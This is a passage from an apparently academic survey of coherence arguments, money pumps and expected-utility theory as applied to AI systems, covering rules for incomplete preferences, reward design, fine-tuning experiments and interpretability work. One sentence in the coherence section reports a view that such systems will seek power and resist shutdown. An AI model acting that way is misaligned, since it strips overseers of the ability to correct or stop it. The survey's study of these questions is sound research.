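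The money pump works only if each payment is worth less to the agent than the trade it pays for. An agent that prefers B to C by less than a cent's worth will refuse to pay a cent to swap C for B. The trader could instead ask for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cent, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that this requires a device to generate the chance, and that arbitrarily small chances need not be available. Some cyclic preferences may therefore be too weak to exploit, although preferences that weak hardly matter to anyone.

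Foresight makes more difference. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and refusing one ends the series. It can work backwards. If it held A and $1, it would accept the last offer and finish with C and no money. So when it holds B and $2, it refuses the second offer, because accepting would lead to that outcome. It therefore pays $1 for B, which it prefers to keeping C and the dollar, and stops. Philosophers who want to defend the axioms look for money pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

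### From money pumps to expected utility

Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to exploitation, because some series of trades would leave it worse off by its own preferences.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid exploitation.
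3. So their preferences will satisfy the axioms, and they will act as if maximising expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

The first premise seems to go back to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which claims to derive expected utility from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. A year later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro described vulnerabilities as flaws that make a system lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which compares the theorems about rational choice to spotlights shining on the same structure from different angles. He argues that if an agent isn't visibly defeating its own aims, we can view its behaviour as maximising expected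 utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. He examined the theorems that people cite for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems link axioms to a way of describing preferences, and neither is about trades or losses. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, so an agent could meet those constraints and still have cyclic preferences.

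The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each observation the agent might make. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a chance above zero. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

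Even without a theorem, money pumps might still support the premise, but they depend on assumptions about how agents handle a series of choices. Thornley focuses on completeness. No single utility function can represent an agent with incomplete preferences, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

### Trading across a gap

The money pump for completeness can exploit the earlier agent that values a car in two ways and has no preference between the car and any sum from $2,000 to $5,000. The agent may buy the car for $3,100 and then sell it for $3,000, losing $100.

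Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, this one doesn't prefer what it gets in either trade to what it gives up, so it could refuse one of them without acting against any preference. Under a rule Thornley proposes, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It turned down $3,100 when it took the car, so it now refuses $3,000.

Thornley also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y if Y is worse than X. This forces the agent to act against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw this choice would not have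 turned X down.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the rule can fail after an agent loses a gamble. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, and loses. Someone then offers it $30. Under the rule as stated, the agent must refuse because $30 is worse than the $40 it turned down, so it gets nothing. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing about the outcome of a gamble in the meantime.

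The other gap concerns future offers. The researcher John Wentworth had suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it prefers to what it has. This also prevents the money pump, because the agent never gives up its $3,100. But suppose it starts with $3,000 and knows that a trader will offer it the car for its $3,000, and then $3,100 for the car. Under Wentworth's rule, it refuses the car and keeps $3,000. Thornley presents this as a drawback of that rule, but his own rule, read literally, allows the same mistake, because an agent that refuses the car hasn't yet been offered $3,100 and so has never turned it down. To avoid the loss, the agent has to compare whole plans and reject any that leads to something worse than another available plan does, which it can do without complete preferences.

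Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this view, the $3,100 it once had is irrelevant, and taking $3,000 for the car is rational. Since the two trades together are irrational, the first must be the mistake. From this he derives a requirement to avoid such first steps, and he uses it to build a money pump that an agent with incomplete preferences must enter. Thornley answers that this might work as an argument about rationality but not as a prediction. To predict that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, one would have to show that they will ignore their own past choices, and they have an obvious reason not to.

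### Replies to Thornley

Some critics replied that Thornley's title is false because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly a coherence theorem. He answered that people can use the term as they like, but that nobody has proved the claim the argument depends on.

A more interesting reply is that his rule makes the agent's gaps disappear from its behaviour. Once the agent has given up $3,100 for the car, it refuses any smaller sum, as if it valued the car at $3,100 or more. After enough choices like this, the agent would appear to have complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this could happen if the agent's past choices were varied enough, but it might take a very long time or never happen. In the example, the agent still has no preference between the car and any sum from $3,100 to $5,000. An observer can predict that it will refuse less than $3,100, but not whether it would sell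 for $4,000.

Another critic argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so only outward behaviour matters. Thornley's answer is related to the problem of redescribing options. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it has lost money for nothing and has a reason to change, but if they are about sequences of trades, it may have got what it wanted. So anyone who predicts that the agent will change is assuming something about what its preferences are about.

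The critics had a stronger argument about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 for B and another $1 for A, and then accepts C plus $1 in exchange for A. It now has C again but is $1 poorer. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because C plus $1 is no worse than anything the agent turned down, and he conceded the point.

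Thornley did not concede that an agent can be exploited if it has a preferential gap between A and C instead of being indifferent. A commenter proposed letting this agent choose between A and C, then offering to trade it B for C and a penny, and then A for B and another penny. If it starts by picking C, it ends up with A but is two cents poorer than if it had picked A at once. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the trades will simply pick A. The commenter then added a one-cent charge for picking A at the start. The agent would pay it, since the alternative leads to A minus two cents. Without the later offers, it might have picked C for free, so it seems to be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't exploitation, because the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

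He also admitted that he had become less sure that advanced AI systems will know which trades are coming. Without that knowledge, the commenter's original pump works, which gives some reason to expect transitive preferences. However, completing an agent's preferences doesn't protect it from surprises. It might turn down $3,100 because it wrongly expects an offer of $3,200, and then receive only $3,000.

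The discussion also produced a weaker theorem that might hold. One commenter conjectured that an unexploitable agent with gaps in its preferences behaves as if it had picked one of several utility functions at random before trading began and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and pointed to a similar published result. For example, if the agent that owns the $3,100 settles on valuing the car at $2,000, it refuses the first trade, and if it settles on $5,000, it refuses the second. Either way, it avoids losing $100. Such an agent acts coherently within each series of trades, but a single utility function fitted to many series could not predict its behaviour.

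### Whether capable systems would bother

Adam Bales, another philosopher, rejects both premises. He also rejects a third, that if we know a system maximises expected utility, we can predict what it will do. The argument needs this premise to be useful.

Bales accepts that there are money pumps for transitivity and independence, and suspects that the one for completeness also works if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour. But he finds none for continuity. An agent might violate continuity by preferring A to B and B to C but refusing to accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. The worst anyone can do to such an agent is charge it a fixed price to remove tiny risks. It will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of C, just as it will to avoid a 10% chance. This isn't a sure loss, since the agent gets the reduction in risk it paid for, though it may look unwise.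 Bales thinks a system built to prevent suffering might reasonably behave like this if it regarded some outcome as infinitely bad.

His case against the second premise is that immunity to money pumps takes resources and may not be worth much. A money pump works only if someone knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. That person could often exploit the system in another way, such as by lying about what the goods are worth, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. The effort of removing every inconsistency could instead go into teaching the system about the stock market. Checking all of a system's preferences against one another also takes a very large amount of computation if the system distinguishes many possible states of the world.

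Bales cites company boards as evidence that successful organisations tolerate inconsistency. A board's majority votes can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, yet competition hasn't driven boards to abandon voting. The comparison is helpful but limited, because directors talk to each other and would notice if a supplier kept selling them the same three products in turn.

A system might even have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. A successor with transitive preferences could not share all three of these, and might instead prefer A to C. The successor would then spend resources on exchanging C for A, which its designer considers a change for the worse.

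The third premise fails because any behaviour can be redescribed as maximising some utility function. Bales concludes that we can't infer anything about a system's actions from the argument without also assuming what kinds of things the system values. He still thinks that the work of making AI systems capable will push them towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others are likely to exploit them. He would combine the expected utility model with others, such as game theory and looser ideas about goals.

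### Is there pressure towards coherence?

The weaker claim has had defenders for some time. Katja Grace, for example, has argued that considerations of this kind push agents towards goal-directed behaviour, even though the situations in which an agent would lose may never arise. The case is good for probabilities, and it doesn't require a trader. Suppose training penalises the forecaster that gives rain and no rain 60% each by the sum of its squared errors. Its penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while forecasts of 50% each would have a penalty of 0.50 in both cases. Training on outcomes therefore pushes against this kind of incoherence even if nobody tests for it.

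There is some evidence that training can make models less exploitable. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced the violations that a bettor could exploit, though the training did not target consistency. However, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, still found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts of stock returns. The incoherence was worse when the events had richer logical relations to one another, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

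Preferences are a harder case because they can't be checked against the world as right or wrong. If developers train a purchasing agent on how much money it has left, paying $3 to end up with the item it started with lowers its score, so training should remove that habit. No such score exists for ranking two patients or two moral wrongs. The training signal for those rankings often comes from human raters who disagree with one another, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that learns from all of them to end up with a single ranking. The lower cycle rates in larger models are some evidence of pressure towards transitivity, but part of the drop may occur because their answers vary less at random.

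The pressure is also to avoid losing money, which a system can do without acquiring complete preferences. Keeping a record of what it turned down may be easier than working out exactly how much it values everything. A commenter on Thornley's post replied that an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences is almost an expected utility maximiser anyway. That is true, but Thornley's rule works for any number of gaps, and an agent with many of them may behave quite differently. So systems do seem to face pressure to avoid waste, but much weaker pressure to adopt a single utility function.

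### Resets, copies and refusals

Thornley's rule requires memory, and many language models start each conversation without any. If a model gives up $3,100 for the car in one conversation, it can't apply the rule in the next unless someone tells it about the earlier trade. Wentworth's rule suits such a model better, because the model needs to know only what it holds now. It will miss some profitable sequences of trades, but as long as its strict preferences contain no cycle, each trade gets it something it prefers, and it can't end up with something it likes less than what it had before. A developer could also give the model a record of past trades or an arbitrary fixed price for the car.

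A reset may also leave nothing to lose. If a model's only output is that it would pay $1 to swap C for B, and the conversation then ends, nobody loses money. Exploitation requires something that lasts between trades, usually a customer's account.

Running many copies on one account makes the problem worse. One copy can buy the car while another sells it, so remembering its own choices doesn't help a copy prevent this unless the copies share a record. Suppose each copy accepts half of the trades about which it has no preference. A trader who offers 1,000 copies the car for $3,100, then offers other copies $3,000 for each car sold, will complete about 250 round trips and make about $25,000 on them.

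A trader who can make offers to many copies of a model can profit even if the model's preferences are consistent. Suppose a model ranks $3,100 above $3,000 and chooses accordingly in 95% of trials. If 1,000 copies are offered a swap of $3,100 for $3,000, about 50 will accept, losing $5,000 in total. Random errors that matter little in a single conversation thus provide a steady income to someone who can make offers for free. For deployed systems, a low error rate may therefore matter more than a slightly higher score on a test of transitivity.

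The simplest defence against exploitation is to decline trades. An agent with cyclic preferences can't lose by trading if it never trades, and it loses less if it refuses only the last step of a money pump. Violating an axiom therefore doesn't make exploitation inevitable, though either policy may lead the agent to refuse trades it would have liked. Most preference tests remove this defence by forcing a choice, but a deployed assistant can usually say no, stop at a spending limit or ask its user.

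### Offering the trades

Andrews says that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and describes the models' incoherence as directly exploitable. It is unclear from this description whether the models accepted a series of trades or the researchers calculated the losses from separate answers. The difference matters because a model that gives cyclic answers to three separate questions might stop accepting trades as its balance fell.

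Andrews and Sarkar's measure is a calculation of the second kind, based on a model's stated forecasts. Economists make a similar calculation for purchases. In the apples and pears example, a trader with access to both sets of prices could buy each basket where it costs 8 points and sell it to the model for 10, making 4 points in total. The model would pay no more than it paid in the shop, so the 4 points are the savings it missed.

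A direct test of exploitation would give the model a balance and some goods, offer one trade at a time and always allow it to refuse. Running the same offers with and without a record of earlier trades would show how much remembering those trades protects the model. The tester should also include trades that are bad by any standard, such as paying $3,100 to receive $3,000. If the model accepts these about as often as it accepts the steps of a money pump, its losses come from careless answers, and making its preferences more consistent would not save it much money.

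## AI systems built to follow a decision procedure

Suppose a program that plans routes for a delivery van stores a 20% chance of a jam on the motorway and a utility for each journey time. The side roads always take 50 minutes, which has a utility of 0.7. The motorway takes half an hour (utility 1) if it is clear and an hour and a half (utility 0) if it is jammed. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is higher than 0.7, so the program chooses the motorway. If a traffic report raises the chance of a jam to 40%, the motorway's expected utility drops to 0.6 and the program switches to the side roads.

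Systems built to follow a decision procedure are the clearest case for the implementation view, because anyone can open the program and find the probabilities, the utilities, and the code that multiplies, adds and compares them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) defines agency by internal architecture of this kind. The capacities it lists include representing the environment and the available behaviours, having goals, assigning expected values to behaviours, and choosing on that basis. Each capacity comes in degrees, so a robotic vacuum cleaner counts as a modest sort of agent.

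Few useful systems can do the whole calculation. A planner with two possible actions and two possible observations at each of five steps has 31 points at which it might have to act, and so 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) complete plans. Working backwards from the last step avoids comparing whole plans, but the number of points still roughly doubles with each extra step, reaching about a quadrillion at 50 steps. The researcher Paul Christiano doubts, in his blog post *Indirect decision theory* (on Arbital), that even superintelligent systems will simply compute an expected utility for every action and take the best. He allows that maximisation might still be a useful principle for organising a system whose parts work in other ways.

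### Ten samples

One common shortcut is to imagine a few ways each option could turn out and average their utilities. Suppose an agent's stored utility function is the amount of money it receives, and it estimates the value of a gamble from 10 random samples. It has to choose between a sure 5 and a 1% chance of 1,000. The gamble's expected utility is 10, twice that of the sure 5. But the chance that none of the 10 samples contains a win is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the agent then estimates the gamble at 0 and takes the 5. Otherwise it estimates the gamble at 100 or more and takes the gamble. Its estimates are correct on average, but it usually chooses the option with the lower expected utility.

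Its choices also violate independence. Offered a sure 70 or a 10% chance of 1,000, it takes the gamble 65% of the time, because one win in 10 samples is enough to raise its estimate to 100. If both chances are divided by ten, it chooses between a 10% chance of 70 and a 1% chance of 1,000. It then estimates the 10% chance of 70 as better in 59% of cases and the 1% chance of 1,000 as better in only 10%. In the rest, neither set of samples contains a win, so both estimates are 0. This is a common ratio effect, but in the opposite direction to the one usually found in people. An agent can therefore follow a reasonable approximation to expected utility and still fail a test of the axioms.

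One reason to treat the stored function, rather than the choices, as the agent's preference is that it can be used to predict how the agent will choose when its estimates improve. With 100 samples, the agent takes the original gamble 63% of the time, and with 1,000 samples about 93%. An agent that really disliked long shots would keep taking the 5 however accurately it estimated the odds. Someone who wants to repair the sampling agent should therefore give it more samples rather than change its values.

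The choices matter more to whoever owns the money, since a customer is no richer because her agent had the right utility function. The stored function also has no claim to be a preference merely because it is there. If a programmer left a utility function in a file that the rest of the program never read, nobody would say the program preferred what the file recommended. What makes the stored function a preference, on the implementation view, is that it controls the choices, so that changing its entries would change what the agent does. The sampling agent meets that condition, so it seems right to say that it prefers the gamble and estimates badly. (Whether 10 samples might be the best use of limited computing time is a question about bounded optimality.)

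### Problems small enough to list

More samples don't help with an outcome that the planner can't represent. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility therefore restricts AI systems to what Savage called small worlds. Savage's proverb for a small world was "Look before you leap", because an agent there can work out all the relevant consequences before it acts. For large worlds, where it can't, he used "Cross that bridge when you come to it". The route planner is in a small world as long as jams are the only thing that goes wrong. If a flood closes the side roads, the planner has no probability or utility for that outcome. A programmer could add an outcome called "something else", but would have to decide how good or bad it is.

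Naudé concludes that the AI systems of 2023 were confined to narrow applications, such as chatbots and search engines, and that concerns about whether their goals match ours may become less urgent. The argument is persuasive for explicit planners, but chatbots are a poor example. A language model doesn't work from a list of outcomes, so it can discuss the flood without anyone having listed it. The limit Naudé found applies to the procedure, and systems that work differently can escape it. A planner with a small model of the world can still do harm, for example by losing real money when it trades shares using an incomplete list of possible outcomes.

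### When rewards imply probabilities

In reinforcement learning, designers don't have to write in the probabilities. The learner acts, observes the result and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the learner to collect more total reward. Some learners store an estimate of the future reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate, much as the route planner does. Others store only a probability of taking each action and raise it after good results, so they need not contain anything that works as an expected utility.

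Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, show what consistency requires of either kind of learner. They take the rewards as given and derive probabilities, the reverse of von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. Their agent considers contracts, each of which specifies a reward or a loss for every event that might happen. Four conditions define a rational agent:

- Completeness: it finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
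- Reversal: it accepts a contract if and only if it would reject the same contract with gains and losses swapped.
- Addition: if it accepts two contracts, it also accepts any combination of them, in any amounts.
- Sure results: it accepts any contract that can't lose and doesn't accept one that loses in every event.

They prove from these conditions that there is exactly one set of probabilities under which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. Suppose an agent accepts a contract that gives a reward of 2 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, but rejects one that gives 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Its probability of rain must lie between 1/3 and 1/2. Its choices on further contracts narrow the range to a single number.

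The sampling agent breaks these rules. Suppose 100 numbered tickets cost 5 each and exactly one will pay 1,000. If we count the agent's usual answer as its preference, it rejects every ticket. The reversal and addition conditions then require it to reject all 100 together. But the full set costs 500 and pays 1,000 for certain, so rejecting it violates the condition on sure results.

Sunehag and Hutter call the probabilities implicit because the decision maker, which could be a human, a dog, a computer or a set of rules, might reach its decisions without using probabilities. An agent with only one task may not need even implicit probabilities. To choose between two pizza companies with the same prices and equally good pizza, it only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time. Exact probabilities follow only for an agent that has an opinion on every possible contract, which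 is a strong form of completeness.

### When preferences fit a reward

A designer usually knows what she wants and has to turn it into a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible, since all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions under which he is right.

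They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u represents them, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises u. This amount may depend on everything that happened before, whereas reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a method of solving a long problem one step at a time, and so fit into many existing algorithms.

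A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A mean that t happens first and A follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for each t there is a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r for which

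u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where u represents the preferences and an empty history has a utility of 0. One half of the proof is easy to see, since subtracting the equation for one future from the equation for another cancels r(t) and leaves the fifth axiom.

Suppose a restaurant wants its cooking robot to alternate between soup and salad. After soup it should prefer salad, which by the fifth axiom means that u(salad) is greater than u(soup). After salad it should prefer soup, which means that u(soup) is greater than u(salad). No Markov reward can express this goal, although the goal isn't irrational. The designer can solve this by letting the robot observe which dish it served last and rewarding it for serving the other one. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the robot's situation, much as the consistency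 of a guest's choices depends on how we describe the apples.

Other goals conflict with the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal that limits an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot has to make as many deliveries as it can while breaking no more than one parcel a day on average. Route A gives 10 deliveries and no breakages, and route B gives 14 deliveries and two breakages, so the robot must prefer A. Now mix each route equally with a day off. The mixture with A averages 5 deliveries and no breakages. The mixture with B averages 7 deliveries and one breakage, which is within the limit, so the robot should now prefer the mixture with B.

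A reward also can't represent a gap in the designer's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward rules out incomparable ends. If a hospital hasn't decided how to rank two patients, giving each outcome a number will either rank them or treat them as equal.

### From the designer's reward to the trained system

These results concern the preferences that go into a reward, which the trained agent may not share. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the agent's preferences from its designer's, and they note that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. The reward function is usually part of the training program. After training, the agent may never receive another reward, and its behaviour may come from habits that happened to earn reward during training.

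Finding a reward that fits the finished agent's behaviour would not show that the agent was built to follow a decision procedure. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes how to construct such a reward for any fixed rule for choosing actions, by assigning 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 whenever it doesn't. The table-driven program from the beginning of the report maximises a reward of this kind.

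Abel and Ho describe a better test from psychology, called reward devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to find water in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, that is evidence that it was pursuing the water and not just repeating a route. A tester could do the same with the delivery robot by changing where the parcels should go.

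A language model is even less like the route planner. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it using feedback, often people's judgments about which of two responses is better. They may turn those judgments into a reward and train the model with an algorithm that maximises it. But nobody programs the model itself with probabilities, utilities or an instruction to multiply them. If it computes expected utilities, that is because training happened to produce a mechanism for doing so.

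### Training in a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster tried to train a preference into a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, continuing its training on new examples, towards two levels of risk aversion in their formula μ − β(μ² + σ²). For each pair of portfolios, they subtracted B's score under the formula from A's and multiplied the difference by a constant. They then trained the model to bring the difference between its logits for the letters A and B close to that number.

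An earlier version of the training focused on these gaps. The later version added penalties for unwanted behaviours, such as favouring a position or changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appeared. The table's last column gives the effect of the third portfolio in percentage points of expected return, converted by the same rough method as before.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Measured β | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives (index) | Effect of third portfolio |
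|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0091 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.2 points |
| Earlier training, target 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 1.3 |
| Earlier training, target 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| Later training, target 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.6 |
| Later training, target 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.1 |

The models came very close to both targets on portfolios they had not seen in training. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals for the later models. Intervals calculated from their standard errors exclude both targets, but the misses are too small to matter much to an investor. The change in risk attitude was large enough to reverse the earlier choice between a risky portfolio and a safe one. The formula ranks the safe one higher at the original β and the risky one higher at all four new values.

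Measured in points of return, teaching the model a risk attitude reduced the effect of the third portfolio by half or more, and penalising the effect directly reduced it further. The index for irrelevant alternatives makes the earlier risk-attitude training look harmful, but that training also made the logits respond 17 to 19 times as strongly to expected return, which lowers the index. Transitivity improved less reliably. In the later model with the 0.0045 target, 5 of 120 sets of three comparisons formed a cycle. The training formula includes a penalty for cycles, but the published list of training examples contains no sets of three comparisons, so the penalty may never have applied.

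### Training on consistent shoppers

Andrews would discourage inconsistency by penalising it during training. Aguiar and Kashaev, in *GARP-EFM*, instead generated training data that satisfied GARP. They worked with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts how a series of numbers will continue. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each of whom divided a budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. The software drew each purchase at random and kept it only if it and the shopper's earlier purchases together satisfied GARP.

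After training on these imaginary shoppers, the model was better at predicting what 154 real people would buy in an experiment. It received each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the next ones. Its error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15, even though most of these people violated GARP. When the model forecast 10 choices ahead, however, its predictions got worse for 33 of the 154.

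The model may have improved for reasons other than the simulated shoppers' consistency, since it also learned from them that people spend a fixed budget and that prices affect what they can afford. Training a second copy on shoppers who chose at random from the same budgets would have separated these effects, but *GARP-EFM* compares the trained model only with the original and with random guesses. The study also doesn't test whether the model's own forecasts satisfy GARP. Even if they did, a model can predict the choices of consistent shoppers without having preferences of its own.

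### Evidence of a procedure

Training a model to pass a test rewards its answers, whatever mechanism produces them. The fine-tuned Llama did well on new pairs of portfolios, so it can't simply have memorised the pairs it was trained on. But it may have learned a score for each combination of return and risk without learning anything about probability. The formula it was trained on equals an expected utility. If the utility of a return x is x − βx², and returns have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected utility is μ − β(μ² + σ²), because the average of x² is μ² + σ². However, the prompts gave the mean and standard deviation directly, so the model never had to weigh one possible return against another.

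One further test is to describe the same portfolio by its possible returns. An even chance of gaining 40% or losing 20% has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, like the risky portfolio above. A model that had acquired the utility function should treat the two descriptions alike. If its trained risk attitude disappeared under the new description, it would have learned only to score portfolios in the original format.

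Other evidence has to come from inside the model. *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes between a model containing information about possible futures, computing something with it, and using the result to choose. A probe that reads a value from a model's activity may only be picking up information that was already in the prompt. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) tries to test whether a language model uses such information in choices involving pain and pleasure. It finds where the model's activity carries information about whether an option involves pain or pleasure and how intense it is, then intervenes there to see whether the model's choice between two numbered options changes.

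Some evidence suggests that models keep track of something like value. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activity that tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. Pushing the activity towards high value suppressed self-correction, and pushing it towards low value made the model backtrack and explore. Training the model to prefer certain behaviours, such as using a particular word, raised their internal value and made the model act more confidently after them. But this signal rates the approach the model is already taking, which is different from calculating the value of several options and choosing the best.

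*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of options. At a given point in a mathematical solution, probes could predict from a model's activity which plausible next tokens were more likely to lead to a correct answer. Choosing tokens with the help of these predictions improved the chance of success. However, an outside program was using the information, and the paper leaves the model's own mechanism to later work.

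A stronger test would check whether the model multiplies the value of each prize by its probability. Suppose researchers found the activity that represents how much a model values $5 million and increased it slightly. If the model computes expected utilities, its valuation of a lottery with a 10% chance of that prize should rise ten times as much as its valuation of one with a 1% chance. If both rose by the same amount, the model would not be weighting the prize by its probability, even if its answers had satisfied the axioms.

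## AI systems as objects of interpretation

Someone who has never seen the route planner's code can still predict where the van will go. She knows that the planner receives traffic reports and tends to pick quick routes, so when the radio reports a jam on the motorway, she expects the van to take the side roads. She might explain the detour by saying that the planner believes the motorway is jammed and wants to save time. On the interpretation view, the planner has this belief and this desire if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

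Philosophers call this view interpretationism, and its best-known versions come from Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis. In what Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Davidson argued that to begin to understand a speaker of an unknown language, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Lewis required an interpretation to attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the subject's life history.

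In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) describes the approach as looking for the beliefs and desires that best rationalise a subject's dispositions to behave. Dispositions include what the subject would do in situations that never arise, so a good interpretation has to fit more than past choices.

### Marion Starlight and the Othello board

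Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models. They state, roughly, that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be simple enough and make accurate predictions in a wide enough range of circumstances. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining it by gravity, but predicts less accurately what apples would do in other circumstances. Explaining why someone buys coffee by describing her cells is far more complicated than attributing a desire for coffee to her, without enough gain in accuracy to justify the complexity.

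The main rival explanation that Lederman and Mahowald consider treats a language model as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what human writers meant. They think this can account for most new sentences, because the words and the ways of combining them come from human text, but it has more trouble with new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no human writer had used it for him. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre explains the answer and predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

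A defender of the library view could look for the intention behind a model's words in the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but they object that a reader would understand a sentence just as well if the wind had blown it into the sand, even though that sentence would mean nothing. They conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

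This is evidence of a rather thin kind of intention, which belongs at most to the model in one conversation and involves no ranking of outcomes. An interpreter needs many choices that make sense together to attribute preferences.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate the question of whether models represent the world from the question of whether they are disposed to act on goals. On the first, they take five conditions from theories of mental representation:

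- The system's internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states help cause its behaviour.
- Its reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- A process of selection, such as evolution or training, produced them.

They argue that language models meet all five. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Researchers could then use probes of the model's activity to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

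Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. They therefore make a stronger case for something like beliefs than for desires, and a test of preferences requires desires.

### When a test presupposes rationality

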